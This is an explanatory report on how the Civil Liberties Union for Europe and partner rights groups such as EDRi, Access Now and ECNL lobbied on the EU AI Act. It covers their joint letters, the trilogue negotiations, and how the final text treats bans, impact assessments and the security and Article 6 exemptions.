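# How the Civil Liberties Union for Europe works with other rights groups on EU AI and surveillance law

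## Liberties, its partners and the law they lobbied on

The Civil Liberties Union for Europe, known as Liberties, is a network of national civil liberties organisations that lobbies the European Union (EU) on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is based in Berlin and has a presence in Brussels. Liberties counted 21 national organisations in its network at the end of 2024. Part of its work concerns artificial intelligence (AI), above all the AI Act, a regulation that the European Commission proposed in 2021 and the EU's legislators adopted in 2024. Liberties did most of that work with other rights groups.

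The network grew out of an older association of civil liberties groups, the European Liberties Platform, according to *Liberties.eu*, a profile by the Sigrid Rausing Trust, one of its funders. It registered under German law in January 2017. Liberties' *About us* describes four methods: lobbying EU institutions and national governments, helping members take cases to court (sometimes in several countries at once), campaigning to the public, and training other organisations to talk about human rights persuasively. Members pay no fee, and Liberties passes some of its money on to them as small grants. Its income in 2024 was about €1.6 million. The members also control the organisation. Their General Assembly approved a new board in December 2025, and all six board members work for organisations in the network (Liberties, 2025).

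Liberties has published different counts of its members. *An Unofficial Amicus Curiae Brief* (2025) gives 22 national organisations, while *Our Network* gave 24 in September 2026. The higher count probably includes associated partners. Liberties admitted two of the three organisations that joined in 2024, Spain's Xnet and Malta's Daphne Caruana Galizia Foundation, as associates rather than full members. Excluding them reduces the 24 to 22. Also excluding Denmark's Nyt Europa, which joined in 2025, leaves 21, which matches the count from the year before.

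### From the rule of law to AI

Liberties calls its annual Rule of Law Report its flagship project, though the report has little to do with technology. Liberties writes it with members and partner groups, and it gives the European Commission evidence for the Commission's own annual review of courts, corruption, media freedom and checks and balances in the member states. Nearly 40 organisations contributed to this year's edition, which has 22 country reports (Liberties, 2026).

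Liberties took up AI as one more means by which a government might escape control. Simon and Day (2023), in *To protect our rights, the EU AI Act must include rule of law safeguards*, explained this reasoning while the Act was in its final negotiations. Both work for Liberties, where Eva Simon leads the technology programme. They argue that the debate on the Act had discussed human rights at length but neglected the rule of law, which they take to include open lawmaking, separation of powers, independent courts and equality before the law. One of their examples is criminal justice, where many systems already use automated decisions to take pressure off judges. If such tools are badly supervised, they threaten the court's independence as well as the defendant's right to a fair trial.

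Simon and Day were more worried about exemptions. Letting governments exempt surveillance systems from the law by invoking national security is riskiest in countries whose institutions are already weak, and the meaning of "national security" varies between member states. Simon and Day pointed to Pegasus, spyware that governments had used against journalists, activists and politicians. They wanted the Act to have no blanket exemption for national security. They also wanted assessments of an AI system's effect on fundamental rights to cover its effect on the rule of law.

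That last demand is hard to put into practice. Simon and Day themselves call the rule of law notoriously hard to define, and an official filling in a form about a benefits algorithm would need a clearer definition. But the approach has a practical use, because the EU has tools for defending the rule of law that go beyond enforcing any single regulation, including withholding funds. In the Hungarian chapter of the 2026 report, Liberties and its Hungarian member argued that new rules on biometric surveillance in public spaces appear to breach the AI Act. They asked the Commission to treat the lack of safeguards on surveillance as a rule-of-law problem and to keep EU money for Hungary frozen.

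### The partner organisations

European Digital Rights (EDRi) is a network of more than 60 organisations that defend rights online. Its Brussels office had 20 staff in April 2026, seven of them working on policy. Over the previous year it worked on encryption, data retention, spyware, age verification and data protection as well as the AI Act (EDRi, 2026). Access Now also specialises in digital rights but works internationally, and has done so for more than 15 years, according to its *Strengthening The Foundation* (2026). AlgorithmWatch, which like Liberties is based in Berlin, investigates how companies and public authorities use automated decisions.

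Amnesty Tech, the technology arm of the global human rights movement Amnesty International, has a Security Lab that examines phones for spyware, a skill lobbying groups seldom have. The MacArthur Foundation's *Defending Online Rights and Freedoms* recounts a Serbian case in which a man named Milanov suspected that someone had hacked his phone while police held it. The lab found traces of spyware and established that someone had extracted data.

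The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the European Civic Forum (ECF) are closer to Liberties in outlook. ECNL's lawyers work on the rules that allow associations to exist, raise money and protest, a field known as civic space. ECF is a membership network of civic associations. It admitted ten more organisations in May 2026, according to its *ECF members gather in Brussels for 2026 general assembly* (2026). Both are concerned with AI chiefly because the authorities can use it against protesters and critics.

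### Who belongs to which network

EDRi's *Annual Report 2025* lists 47 members, 12 affiliates and 9 observers, and neither Liberties nor AlgorithmWatch is among them. EDRi's members ratify the network's strategy and its General Assembly elects the board, so Liberties has no direct say in either. But several organisations in Liberties' own network do belong to EDRi.

| Organisation | In Liberties' network (2026) | In EDRi's network (2025) |
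|---|---|---|
| Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), Germany | Yes | Member |
| Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (HCLU) | Yes | Affiliate |
| Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) | Yes | Affiliate |
| Italian Coalition for Civil Liberties and Rights (CILD) | Yes | Observer |
| Access Now | No | Member |
| ECNL | No | Member |
| Amnesty Tech | No | Observer |
| AlgorithmWatch | No | No |
| European Civic Forum | No | No |

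Liberties' Belgian member is the French-speaking Ligue des droits humains, while EDRi's is the Flemish Liga voor Mensenrechten. These are separate organisations with similar names, so Belgium is not a fifth overlap.

Organisations that belong to both Liberties and EDRi give Liberties an indirect link to EDRi and a way to act with groups outside its own network. In September 2025, for example, Liberties, ECNL and HCLU jointly asked the Commission to start proceedings against Hungary over AI surveillance of a Pride march in Pécs (ECNL, *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act*, 2025). HCLU belongs to both networks, while ECNL belongs only to EDRi.

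Individuals connect the groups too. Karolina Iwańska of ECNL sits on EDRi's board and has written about the AI Act with Liberties' staff. People from ICCL and CILD sit on the board of Liberties. In 2025 Diego Naranjo, EDRi's former head of policy, became an individual observer at EDRi and joined Liberties as its Brussels advocate on digital rights. Liberties' *Europe's Balancing Act* (2025) announced his appointment. Liberties' staff page, *Core Team*, lists the executive director who took over in March 2026 but not Naranjo.

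Liberties appears to have remained outside EDRi in 2026. At EDRi's General Assembly in Warsaw that May, five affiliates became full members and Oxfam Ireland became an observer. *We were present at the EDRi GA for 2026!* (2026), an account by EDRi's Greek member Homo Digitalis, does not list Liberties among the newcomers.

Membership doesn't reliably show which groups work together. AlgorithmWatch, which is also not a member, wrote a joint paper with EDRi, Access Now, Amnesty and ECNL on the AI Omnibus, the 2026 amendment to the AI Act. It published the paper alongside its own *The AI Omnibus*.

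### How the EU makes a law

With few exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose an EU law. The proposal then goes to the European Parliament, whose members are directly elected, and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the national governments. Each prepares its own amended version. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council then meet with the Commission in closed talks known as the trilogue. Once they agree on a common text, the Parliament and the Council each vote on it.

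The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Council settled its position in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023, when the trilogue began. The talks ended in December 2023. Social Europe's *The AI Act deregulation in disguise* describes the news conference late on a Friday night where a commissioner, a Spanish secretary of state speaking for the Council and two members of the Parliament presented the deal. The Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council in May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties were to apply in stages, most of them by August 2026, but the AI Omnibus has since postponed those for high-risk systems.

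Outsiders lose access as a bill moves through this process. Anyone can read the Commission's proposal and answer its consultations. In the Parliament, a lobby group can approach hundreds of members, who propose amendments in public. In the Council, national officials do most of the detailed work behind closed doors. In the trilogue, a handful of people trade clauses, often quickly, and the institutions do not routinely publish the text as it changes. The votes that follow rarely change the agreed text, so the wording is usually settled at the stage where outsiders have the least access.

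Day, Iwańska and colleagues (2024) complained in *Packed with Loopholes*, an analysis for Liberties, ECNL and ECF, that rights groups had little opportunity for input in the Council and the trilogue, while business lobbyists, police and security services had great influence. They were participants who had lost several of their main points, so their claim about influence needs better evidence than their own word. The lack of access, however, follows from the procedure itself.

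Outsiders could still see what the negotiators had to choose between. An open letter of September 2023, which Liberties drafted with ECF and ECNL and which Statewatch's *Civil society calls on legislators...* reproduces, compared the three texts on the points that mattered most to the signatories:

- **National security.** The Council wanted Article 2 to exclude AI systems developed or used for national security.
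- **Impact assessments.** The Parliament had added a duty, in a new Article 29a, to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights.
- **Exemptions from the high-risk rules.** Both the Council and the Parliament had changed Article 6 so that developers could exempt their own systems. The Commission's original had no such exemption.

The groups were therefore in a weaker position on Article 6 than elsewhere. On impact assessments they could support the Parliament against the Council, but on Article 6 both legislators had already moved away from them, so they could only ask for a return to the Commission's 2021 draft. The comparison also shows that the self-exemption and the national security exemption were already in the legislators' positions before the trilogue, where negotiators settled the final wording. Day and colleagues give the impression that both exemptions originated in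 the trilogue.

### The main concepts of the AI Act

The Act sorts uses of AI by the danger they pose and bans those in its strictest category, **prohibited practices**. Employers and schools may not use systems that claim to recognise emotions. Nobody may build a face recognition database by scraping pictures from the internet or video surveillance. Police may not predict that a person will commit a crime from profiling alone, though they may still use crime statistics to make predictions about neighbourhoods.

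The ban that most concerns civil liberties groups covers remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. Police may do this live in public spaces only to look for missing people and abduction victims, prevent terrorist attacks or identify suspects of serious crimes. Day and colleagues think these exceptions are wide enough to defeat the ban, since a camera network installed for a permitted search can also identify people at a demonstration. Practices missing from the list of bans can still break data protection or anti-discrimination law, but someone usually has to go to court, case by case, to enforce those laws.

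Most of the Act's duties concern **high-risk AI systems**, which are legal but subject to extra requirements. The list of high-risk systems includes those that help decide who receives public benefits, polygraphs and tools for investigating crimes, systems that assess the risk posed by visa or asylum applicants, and systems meant to influence how people vote. It also includes remote biometric identification that the Act does not ban. The Commission reviews the list once a year.

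The law divides responsibility for a high-risk system between two parties. The **provider**, such as a company that sells face recognition software, develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name. It must monitor risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, use good data, guard against bias and keep technical documentation. The **deployer**, such as a police force that runs the software, uses the system in its own work.

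Deployers, mainly public bodies and private companies that provide public services, must carry out a **fundamental rights impact assessment** (FRIA) before first using a high-risk system. They must set out whom the system may affect, what harm it could do to their rights, and what they will do if the harm occurs. The Parliament proposed this duty as Article 29a, and it became Article 27 in the final Act.

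The Act does not cover AI developed or used solely for national security, whether a public authority or a private company runs it. Under the Article 6 exemption, a provider may also take a system whose use is on the high-risk list out of this scheme if it judges that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work. Providers cannot use this exemption for systems that profile individuals.

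A provider's judgement under Article 6 also determines the deployer's duties. Suppose a city buys software that summarises benefit applications for its caseworkers. If the software counts as high-risk, the vendor has to document and monitor it, and the city has to carry out a FRIA before using it. If the vendor concludes that summarising is only preparatory, neither has those duties. A summary that leaves out an applicant's disability could still lead a caseworker to refuse the claim. A national authority, with whatever staff and money it has, would then have to find out that the vendor had misjudged the risk.

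## How the groups divided the work and wrote to the negotiators

Rights groups lobbied on the AI Act mainly through a coalition that EDRi coordinated. A few organisations did most of the drafting, and many more signed the joint letters. Liberties signed some of these letters but not others. It led on one, a September 2023 letter about the rule of law, which it wrote with ECNL and ECF.

### The core group and its specialists

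The coalition called its inner circle the AI core group. In its closing analysis of the Act, *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (published by AlgorithmWatch, 2024), the coalition thanked the core group for more than three years of work and Sarah Chander for leading it. Chander was a senior policy analyst at EDRi in September 2023 and had moved to the Equinox Initiative for Racial Justice by April 2024. *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society* (Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues, 2024) names only EDRi as the coalition's coordinator, but Access Now shared the job, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *Impact report* (2023). The Fund pools money from foundations and paid many of the groups for their work on AI.

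Ten organisations appear to have been in the coalition's core group. They all signed a letter to the Council in October 2022, which had only about a dozen signatories, and helped draft the coalition's main statement of July 2023. They were Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, Amnesty, ECNL, EDRi, the European Disability Forum (EDF), Fair Trials, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), Poland's Panoptykon Foundation and the Platform for International Cooperation on Undocumented Migrants (PICUM). Liberties did neither, so its Irish member, ICCL, was closer to the centre of the coalition than Liberties itself.

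Most of these organisations had their own subject. PICUM covered migration and ran the #ProtectNotSurveil campaign with EDRi, Access Now and the Refugee Law Lab. The campaign persuaded 200 organisations and academics to demand protection for migrants in the Act. Fair Trials worked on policing and criminal justice, EDF on disability, and ECNL on civic space. ANEC, which represents consumers in standards bodies, worked on the technical standards that companies would follow to comply with the law. ICCL hired a technologist and looked for technical mistakes in the draft. It told its funder that its recommendations had gone into more than 100 amendments, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *Annual Report* (2023).

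Some groups also worked at the national level, which gave them a way to reach the Council. For a long time, AlgorithmWatch was the only non-governmental organisation in Germany focusing on the Act. Panoptykon lobbied the Polish government as well as members of the Parliament.

The dispute over emotion recognition shows why the coalition needed specialists. Technology companies claimed that software for reading emotions helps autistic people. Access Now and EDRi could object on privacy grounds, but they had no standing to say what autistic people want. They asked EDF and the European Council of Autistic People, which doubted that autistic people needed the software or that it could work. The coalition then included the council's views in its position.

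Signing a letter took much less effort. In January 2021, EDRi and 61 other organisations asked the Commission to include "red lines" in its forthcoming proposal (EDRi, *Civil society calls for AI red lines*, 2021). The organisers had circulated a prepared text, *Civil society call for AI red lines*, and asked groups to sign by five o'clock on 7 January.

### Trust between the groups

In 2022 the first sixteen policy grantees of the European AI Fund, later renamed the European AI & Society Fund, reported on their work. According to the Fund's summary, they described strong trust between partners and said they had built broad coalitions quickly. One grantee quoted in the Fund's annual report said coordination had kept the groups from jeopardising each other's lobbying.

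Grantees have a reason to report good cooperation to a funder that promotes it, so the difficulties they reported are more informative. They found it hard to draw in groups with different interests and less expertise, partly because the law borrows its structure from product safety rules and relies heavily on technical standards. An organisation that works with sex workers or asylum seekers had to learn the vocabulary of these rules and standards before it could propose anything.

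The European Network Against Racism signed the coalition's first big statement in November 2021, but recruitment delays held up its own AI project until September 2022. Friends of the Earth Europe worked on AI in farming and had trouble finding partners among the European AI & Society Fund's other grantees because its subject was so far from theirs. In 2023 the grantees were still telling the fund that coalitions across movements took time and money. EDRi used part of its grant to pay members and partners active in the coalition.

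Liberties didn't take part in this reporting, so it isn't among the grantees who praised the coalition's working relationships. Its grant from the Fund ran from February to December 2021 and covered technology used against Covid-19.

### The letters up to the summer of 2023

The groups sent the following main letters while the Act was under negotiation.

| Date | Addressed to | Drafters | Signatories | Liberties |
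|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2021 | Parliament, Council, national governments | EDRi, Access Now and eight others | 115 (later counts are higher) | Absent |
| 17 October 2022 | Czech presidency of the Council, ministers | Not credited | 11 or 12 | Absent |
| 12 July 2023 | Parliament, Council, Commission | 13 groups, including EDRi, Access Now and ECNL | 150 | Signed |
| Second half of 2023, on Article 6 | EU legislators | Not credited | About 118 | Absent |
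| 28 September 2023 | EU legislators | Liberties, ECF, ECNL | 68 | Drafted and coordinated |
| 23 October 2023 | Parliament's two lead negotiators | Not credited | 12 | Absent |
| 8 December 2023 | Parliament, Council, Commission | Not credited | 70 groups, 34 individuals | Signed |

In November 2021 neither the Parliament nor the Council had settled its position, so the coalition could still hope to add to the law. It set out nine goals and, for most of them, named the articles it wanted to change. Amnesty published the full text as *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021). The Commission had proposed to ban only live remote biometric identification by police, with exceptions. The groups wanted the ban to cover all users and recorded footage, with no exceptions. They also asked for bans on emotion recognition, on predicting crime and on profiling migrants in ways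 that restrict the right to seek asylum.

The groups also wanted more duties for organisations that use AI, since the Commission had put nearly all the duties on those that develop it. These organisations would have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before deploying any high-risk system and put the results in a public database. People affected would get a right to an explanation and a remedy. The groups objected to the Commission's estimate that each country would need only 1 to 25 full-time staff for supervision.

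Legislators had not yet added a national security exemption or self-exemption under Article 6, so the groups did not mention them. By October 2022 the Council's draft contained a broad exemption for national security, a narrower definition of AI and special secrecy for police and migration authorities. The core group objected to all three in its letter to the Czech government, which was chairing the Council. The European Disability Forum counted twelve signatories but named eleven.

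The groups issued their July 2023 statement as the trilogue was getting under way, when they had a Parliament text to defend. Computer Weekly's *Civil society groups call on EU to put human rights at centre* reported that the Parliament had opted for a complete ban on predictive policing and a public register that included systems used by public bodies, while the Council wanted more secrecy about police use. The groups asked for more than the Parliament had offered on some points. According to Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*, they wanted no exceptions to the ban on remote biometric identification, whereas the Parliament would have allowed some searches of recorded footage. They also wanted public interest organisations to be able to file complaints without acting for a particular victim.

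The groups opposed both the Council's and the Parliament's versions of Article 6 because each would let a company decide whether the law applied to it. The Council wanted to exempt systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. The Parliament wanted to let developers judge whether their system posed a significant risk, provided they notified an authority, which would have three months to respond. Later that year the groups wrote a separate statement on Article 6, which Access Now published as *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*.

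Many consumer organisations signed this statement, including BEUC, the European consumer federation. The groups argued that countries would interpret "high-risk" differently and so fragment the single market, and that careful developers would lose out to unscrupulous ones. These arguments could persuade a legislator who cared little about surveillance. But the groups asked only for the Commission's original wording and didn't suggest a narrower exemption. Under that wording, even a minor clerical tool would have carried the full set of duties if its purpose was on the high-risk list.

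### The rule of law letter

Amnesty hosts the full text of the September letter, *The AI Act Must Protect the Rule of Law*. The letter repeated the coalition's existing demands on impact assessments, national security and Article 6, but argued for them in a new way, starting from the limits that law places on governments.

The groups wanted the impact assessments in the Parliament's Article 29a to cover every high-risk system. They noted that the EU's Digital Services Act already makes very large online platforms assess the risks they create. Because governments are responsible for upholding the rule of law, the groups thought public authorities, including the police, should have to assess their own systems too. They also wanted authorities to publish the findings, which can help people challenge decisions and help journalists learn which systems the police use.

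**National security.** The groups accepted that national security can justify limits on rights, but they wanted each exception judged individually under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Like Simon and Day, they pointed to the term's uncertain meaning and to Pegasus. Governments had a serious legal counterargument, because the EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The EU's Court of Justice has nevertheless ruled that a government can't escape EU law merely by invoking national security. The groups cited the court's case law but didn't answer the treaty argument directly.

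In July the coalition had argued that letting suppliers exempt themselves would favour large technology companies. Liberties and its partners were more concerned that public bodies such as a police force or a welfare office could escape their own duties because of a supplier's decision. The groups called this arbitrary and asked for a return to the Commission's version of Article 6(2).

Liberties publicised the letter with a press release, *Civil Society Calls on EU Legislators to Ensure the AI Act Protects*, and linked it to the Euronews op-ed by Simon and Day. In the release, Orsolya Reich, who worked on technology at Liberties, made the same points as the op-ed about automated decisions in courts and about Pegasus.

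In the release, Liberties also said the signatories wanted rule of law standards added to the impact assessments. Liberties' *The AI Act Must Protect the Rule of Law*, a summary for its own readers, likewise proposed "an added layer" in FRIAs. This was the most original part of Liberties' position, but it wasn't among the three demands in the letter that 68 organisations signed. In the letter, the groups asked for assessments in line with the Parliament's text and said more vaguely that AI systems should respect the EU's values.

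What Liberties and its two partners added is clearer from the list of signatories, which includes 54 national organisations from 23 countries, 21 of them in the EU. Some were general civic groups, such as Ireland's association of charities, The Wheel, and the National Federation of Polish NGOs. Four Hungarian and four Romanian organisations signed, none of which is on Access Now's list for the July statement. This gave the letter support in Hungary, where an argument about weak institutions was especially relevant.

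The press coverage helped the better-known signatories more than the three drafters. Agence Europe's *AI Act, some sixty organisations call for mandatory impact assessments of AI* opens by naming Amnesty, Access Now and EDRi, but none of the drafters.

### The last weeks of the trilogue

By October the coalition was mainly trying to stop the Parliament from giving way. The day before a trilogue meeting, twelve groups wrote to Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, who negotiated for the Parliament. In the letter, which Amnesty published as *Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections* (2023), the groups asked them to keep the bans, the impact assessments and the prohibition on exporting banned systems. They warned that two and a half years of work would be wasted if the Parliament gave these up.

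In early December, EDRi (2023) publicised a call by 16 organisations for the Council to regulate AI in policing, migration and national security. The last letter, "Do not trade away our rights!", followed on 8 December, when the final negotiation had already overrun. The signatories accused governments of "extremist demands" and asked all three institutions to reject any deal that legalised discriminatory police AI. Amnesty published the letter in *NGOs and experts warn AI Act negotiators* (2023).

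Liberties signed the December letter early. It was among the 55 organisations and 26 individuals on the version in EuroMed Rights' *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023). In the end, 70 organisations and 34 individuals signed. The individuals included Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League. They lent the letter some expert authority, but it came too late to give the negotiators new wording or evidence.

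### How far Liberties led

The record doesn't show that Liberties led on the AI Act as a whole, although its *Annual Report 2023* claims "a leading stance" on rights-based approaches to new technology, including AI. Liberties drafted one of the seven letters in the table and signed two others. It didn't help draft the 2021 or July 2023 statements, and the coalition's closing analysis names nobody from Liberties as a contributor.

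Liberties appears to have led on the rule of law argument, jointly with ECF and ECNL, and supported other groups on the rest of the AI Act. Its own report lists the Act among the laws that Liberties "closely followed", and the technology chapter has sections on the Digital Services Act, privacy and political advertising but none on the AI Act. By contrast, according to the report, Liberties spearheaded a coalition's lobbying of the Parliament on the EU's directive against abusive lawsuits.

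Liberties didn't necessarily disagree with a letter it didn't sign. It did not sign the separate Article 6 statement, but its Hungarian, Irish, Italian and Belgian members did, and Liberties made the same demand in September. It may have missed a deadline or left the matter to its members. Lack of money from the Fund isn't enough to explain Liberties' smaller role, because ECNL and Amnesty weren't among the Fund's policy grantees in 2021 or 2022 either, and both were in the inner circle.

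### What a joint letter can do

A joint letter can give legislators text to copy. The 2021 statement was the most useful for this because it came early and went article by article, so a sympathetic member of the Parliament could turn a paragraph into an amendment with little work. Access Now reported to the European AI & Society Fund that members had tabled all of its amendments, many of them through one or both of the lead negotiators. However, tabling an amendment is easy and is little indication of whether it will be adopted.

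A letter can also help a negotiator who already agrees with it. Benifei could use the letter in October to show the other side that giving up the bans would bring public criticism. According to the European AI & Society Fund, he had acknowledged at public events that campaigns by Access Now and EDRi helped put facial recognition on the agenda. His acknowledgement is better evidence of influence than the groups' own opinion, although the report of it comes from their funder.

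The number of signatures is harder to interpret. The published text of the 2021 statement gives 114 organisations, AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* gives 115, and EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021) gives EDRi and 119 others. The Fund later gave 123. Networks and their members count separately, so Liberties and its members account for at least five of the 68 names in September. Access Now's list for July includes the German group D64 twice and ECNL as both a drafter and a signatory. Other signatories came from Liberia, Nepal and Paraguay, and their support probably put little electoral pressure on members of the Parliament.

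A signature also does not show how much an organisation cares about each demand. EDRi described the 2021 statement as a "baseline agreement" and noted that some signatories had more extensive positions. A group that joined because of disability access counted as much as any other signatory in support of the demands on border surveillance.

The coalition probably helped shape the Parliament's position, but EDRi went too far when it told the Fund that without the coalition "there wouldn't be any of the achievements" in that position. The EU's data protection authorities had called for the main bans in a joint opinion, as the groups reminded Benifei and Tudorache, and the Parliament might have adopted some of those bans on that advice alone.

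## What the coalition won and lost in the AI Act

In June 2023, the Parliament adopted much of what the coalition wanted, but its negotiators gave up a good part of it in the trilogue. In its 2023 impact report, the European AI & Society Fund counted four victories for its grantees in the Parliament, on biometric identification, emotion recognition, predictive policing and human rights assessments. The final Act has rules on all four, but each is weaker than the groups had asked for.

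Rights groups compared the final text with their demands in two analyses from April 2024: the coalition's closing analysis, which Amnesty hosts on its website, and *Packed with Loopholes* by Day and colleagues.

| Demand | Text adopted in 2024 | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment (FRIA) for every high-risk system, with outside consultation | FRIA mainly for public bodies and providers of public services; no duty to consult outsiders or prevent harm | 27 |
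| Public database of high-risk systems and their users | Public for most uses; closed for policing and migration | 49, 71 |
| No self-exemption from the high-risk rules | Exemption kept, with documentation and registration | 6, 49 |
| No blanket national security exemption | Exemption kept | 2 |
| Full ban on remote biometric identification in public | Ban on live use by police, with exceptions; conditions for recorded footage | 5, 26 |
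| Full ban on emotion recognition | Ban at work and in education only | 5 |
| Full ban on predictive policing | Ban on predictions about individuals from profiling alone | 5 |
| Rights to complain and to an explanation | Both included, with limits | 85, 86 |
| Accessibility for disabled people | Duty for high-risk systems only | 16 |
| No export of banned systems | Nothing | None |

### The assessments and the database

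Suppose a welfare office wants to use software that flags benefit claims for fraud checks, and its fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) shows that the software flags claims from single mothers far more often than other claims. Under Article 27, the office must record this risk and its planned response, and notify the national authority that enforces the Act. It doesn't have to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and the article doesn't stop it from using the software, though discrimination law might.

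The negotiators also removed a requirement to consult civil society and the people affected. The coalition says this happened in the last stages of the talks. The Act also leaves out Liberties' own proposal, an assessment of the effect on the rule of law.

The database was a clearer gain. The Commission had wanted only providers to register, and the coalition says it persuaded legislators to add deployers. Public authorities must now enter the high-risk systems they use, with a summary of the FRIA, although private companies need not. But in policing, migration, asylum and border control, providers and authorities file fewer details, in a section the public cannot see. A journalist could look up the software a ministry uses to screen job applicants but not the face recognition the police use. Police and border agencies' use of AI is growing. According to Statewatch's *Cop out*, the EU's police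 agency, Europol, is adopting machine learning and better facial recognition, and its border agency, Frontex, is deploying new surveillance technology. AI in the EU's large migration databases doesn't have to comply with the Act until 2030.

The coalition seems to have overstated its loss on complaints. It objected that public interest organisations could not complain to the authorities, but Article 85 allows any "natural or legal person" to do so, which on a plain reading includes an association. Day and colleagues describe the gap more precisely, explaining that an association can represent victims only where consumer rights are involved. It could therefore act for people harmed by credit scoring but not for protesters whom the police had identified using facial recognition. The authority must take a complaint into account but does not have to answer it.

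### The partial bans

The coalition called the bans an important signal but feared they would make matters worse, because a law that lists permitted uses of face recognition can make those uses look legitimate. When negotiators announced their deal in December 2023, Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, described the rule on live biometric identification as a full ban with only three exceptions. In response, Access Now's *What's not in the EU AI Act deal* called such a rule "a guidebook" for using the technology.

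Whether the partial ban is a gain depends on the country. Police can use the exceptions only if a national law allows it, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. In countries without such a law, the ban has no exceptions. But data protection authorities in some countries had already stopped particular uses of face recognition, and Day and colleagues expect governments to cite the Act when they legalise those uses.

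The coalition lost more clearly on recorded footage. Police may run face recognition on it if they can point to a criminal offence, and the coalition noted that suspicion of any crime might be enough, which it considered a lower threshold than existing data protection law sets. The ban on emotion recognition does not cover police and migration authorities, so a border guard may use such software on an asylum seeker, although an employer may not use it on a job applicant. The ban on predictive policing does not apply to software that supports an officer's assessment. The Act requires this assessment to rest on objective facts linked to a crime, but an outsider would find that hard to check.

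### Industry and the Article 6 exemption

The coalition blamed "heavy industry lobbying" for the rule that lets providers judge their own systems harmless. Industry did want lighter duties. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed 505 submissions to a consultation the Commission held in 2020, a year before it proposed the Act. Businesses, research institutes, unions and non-profit groups all supported some form of regulation. But businesses worried less about AI's harms and preferred laxer rules than the other groups, and the gap was wider in countries with a strong commercial AI sector.

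Evidence that industry obtained this exemption is thinner. The most detailed account comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) reported that technology companies had lobbied the Commission for "self-assessments" of high-risk systems while it was drafting the Act. That probably meant letting a company check its own compliance instead of hiring an outside auditor. The Commission's proposal already allowed this for most high-risk systems. Article 6, by contrast, lets a company decide that most of the rules don't apply to it at all. The group's later report, *Byte by byte* (2023), is more relevant because it describes a push by large technology companies, supported by major member states, to limit the rules on high-risk AI during the final negotiations.

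The case for some exemption was reasonable, because without one, a program that merely sorts incoming asylum files or spots duplicate applications would carry the full set of duties. Large companies can absorb the cost of those duties more easily than small ones. Companies also argue that strict rules hold back innovation and make European firms less competitive. Tallberg and colleagues treat this as the central conflict over the Act, though they note that researchers disagree about whether regulation stifles innovation or helps it by making the market more predictable.

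Rights groups replied that preparatory work can shape a decision. An official with forty files may rely entirely on the order in which the software presents them. The groups also doubted that national authorities could catch systems that had been wrongly exempted.

The coalition's description of the result as "a self-regulatory exercise" is too harsh, because the exemption covers only certain kinds of task and excludes profiling. A provider must also record its reasoning and register the system, and authorities can overrule the provider. But the negotiators dropped the Parliament's proposal to give an authority three months to object, so a provider can sell a system before having to defend its judgement. Suppliers to police and migration authorities don't have to register publicly, so outsiders will have little chance of noticing if those suppliers judge wrongly.

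Like companies, public authorities that develop their own software can use the exemption, which gave governments their own reason to want it.

### Governments and the security exemptions

On policing, migration and national security, the coalition lost mainly to the member states. *The AI Act Roller Coaster* (2024), by Francesca Palmiotto, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, provides the best independent evidence. It uses process tracing, a method that follows a decision step by step to establish where and why it changed. For a law, this means comparing the positions of the Commission, Council and Parliament with the final text to see which institution changed it and how the institutions justified their choices.

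In a paper whose final version appeared in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* in 2025, Palmiotto found that the trilogue was the pivotal stage for fundamental rights. Compromise was normal, and the Parliament generally succeeded in adding safeguards, but the Council had the most decisive influence on law enforcement, migration and national security. Palmiotto thinks this is because member states were reluctant to give the EU authority over areas they regard as central to national sovereignty.

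Other accounts agree. According to the Green European Journal, France, which wanted AI for fighting crime and terrorism, pressed the Parliament hard to soften its limits on biometric surveillance. *Beyond Code* (Ki, Long and colleagues, 2024), a student research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, interviewed people from six civil society organisations. One belonged to a coalition whose ban on mass surveillance passed in the Parliament but was dropped in the trilogue. Interviewees said officials used arguments about innovation and security to set their concerns aside. Six people out of 17 contacted are too few to represent the field, and all were on the losing side of this issue, but their account of the sequence matches Palmiotto's.

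Process tracing of this kind is better at showing which institution prevailed than who persuaded it. Interior ministries may have needed no persuading, since their own police wanted the tools, but companies that sell surveillance systems had an interest in the same exemptions. The two opponents also worked together at times. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy blocked rules on foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) attributes their change of position to company lobbying.

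### Money and access

Liberties had an income of €1.61 million in 2024 to pay for all its work. According to its *Annual Report 2024*, two grants from the European Commission provided about 54% of this income and the Open Society Foundations provided 24%. Amnesty, a partner on the AI Act, gave €9,600. Liberties spent €901,288 on staff and experts. It reports spending by type of cost, not by subject, so the amount spent on AI is unknown, but it must have been a small part of the total.

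Liberties says it does not accept government funding, which is true only if grants from the Commission do not count. The grants did not stop it from criticising the Commission. Day and colleagues, for example, call the Commission's original AI framework flawed. But the grants do leave Liberties exposed, because the Commission could withdraw more than half its budget.

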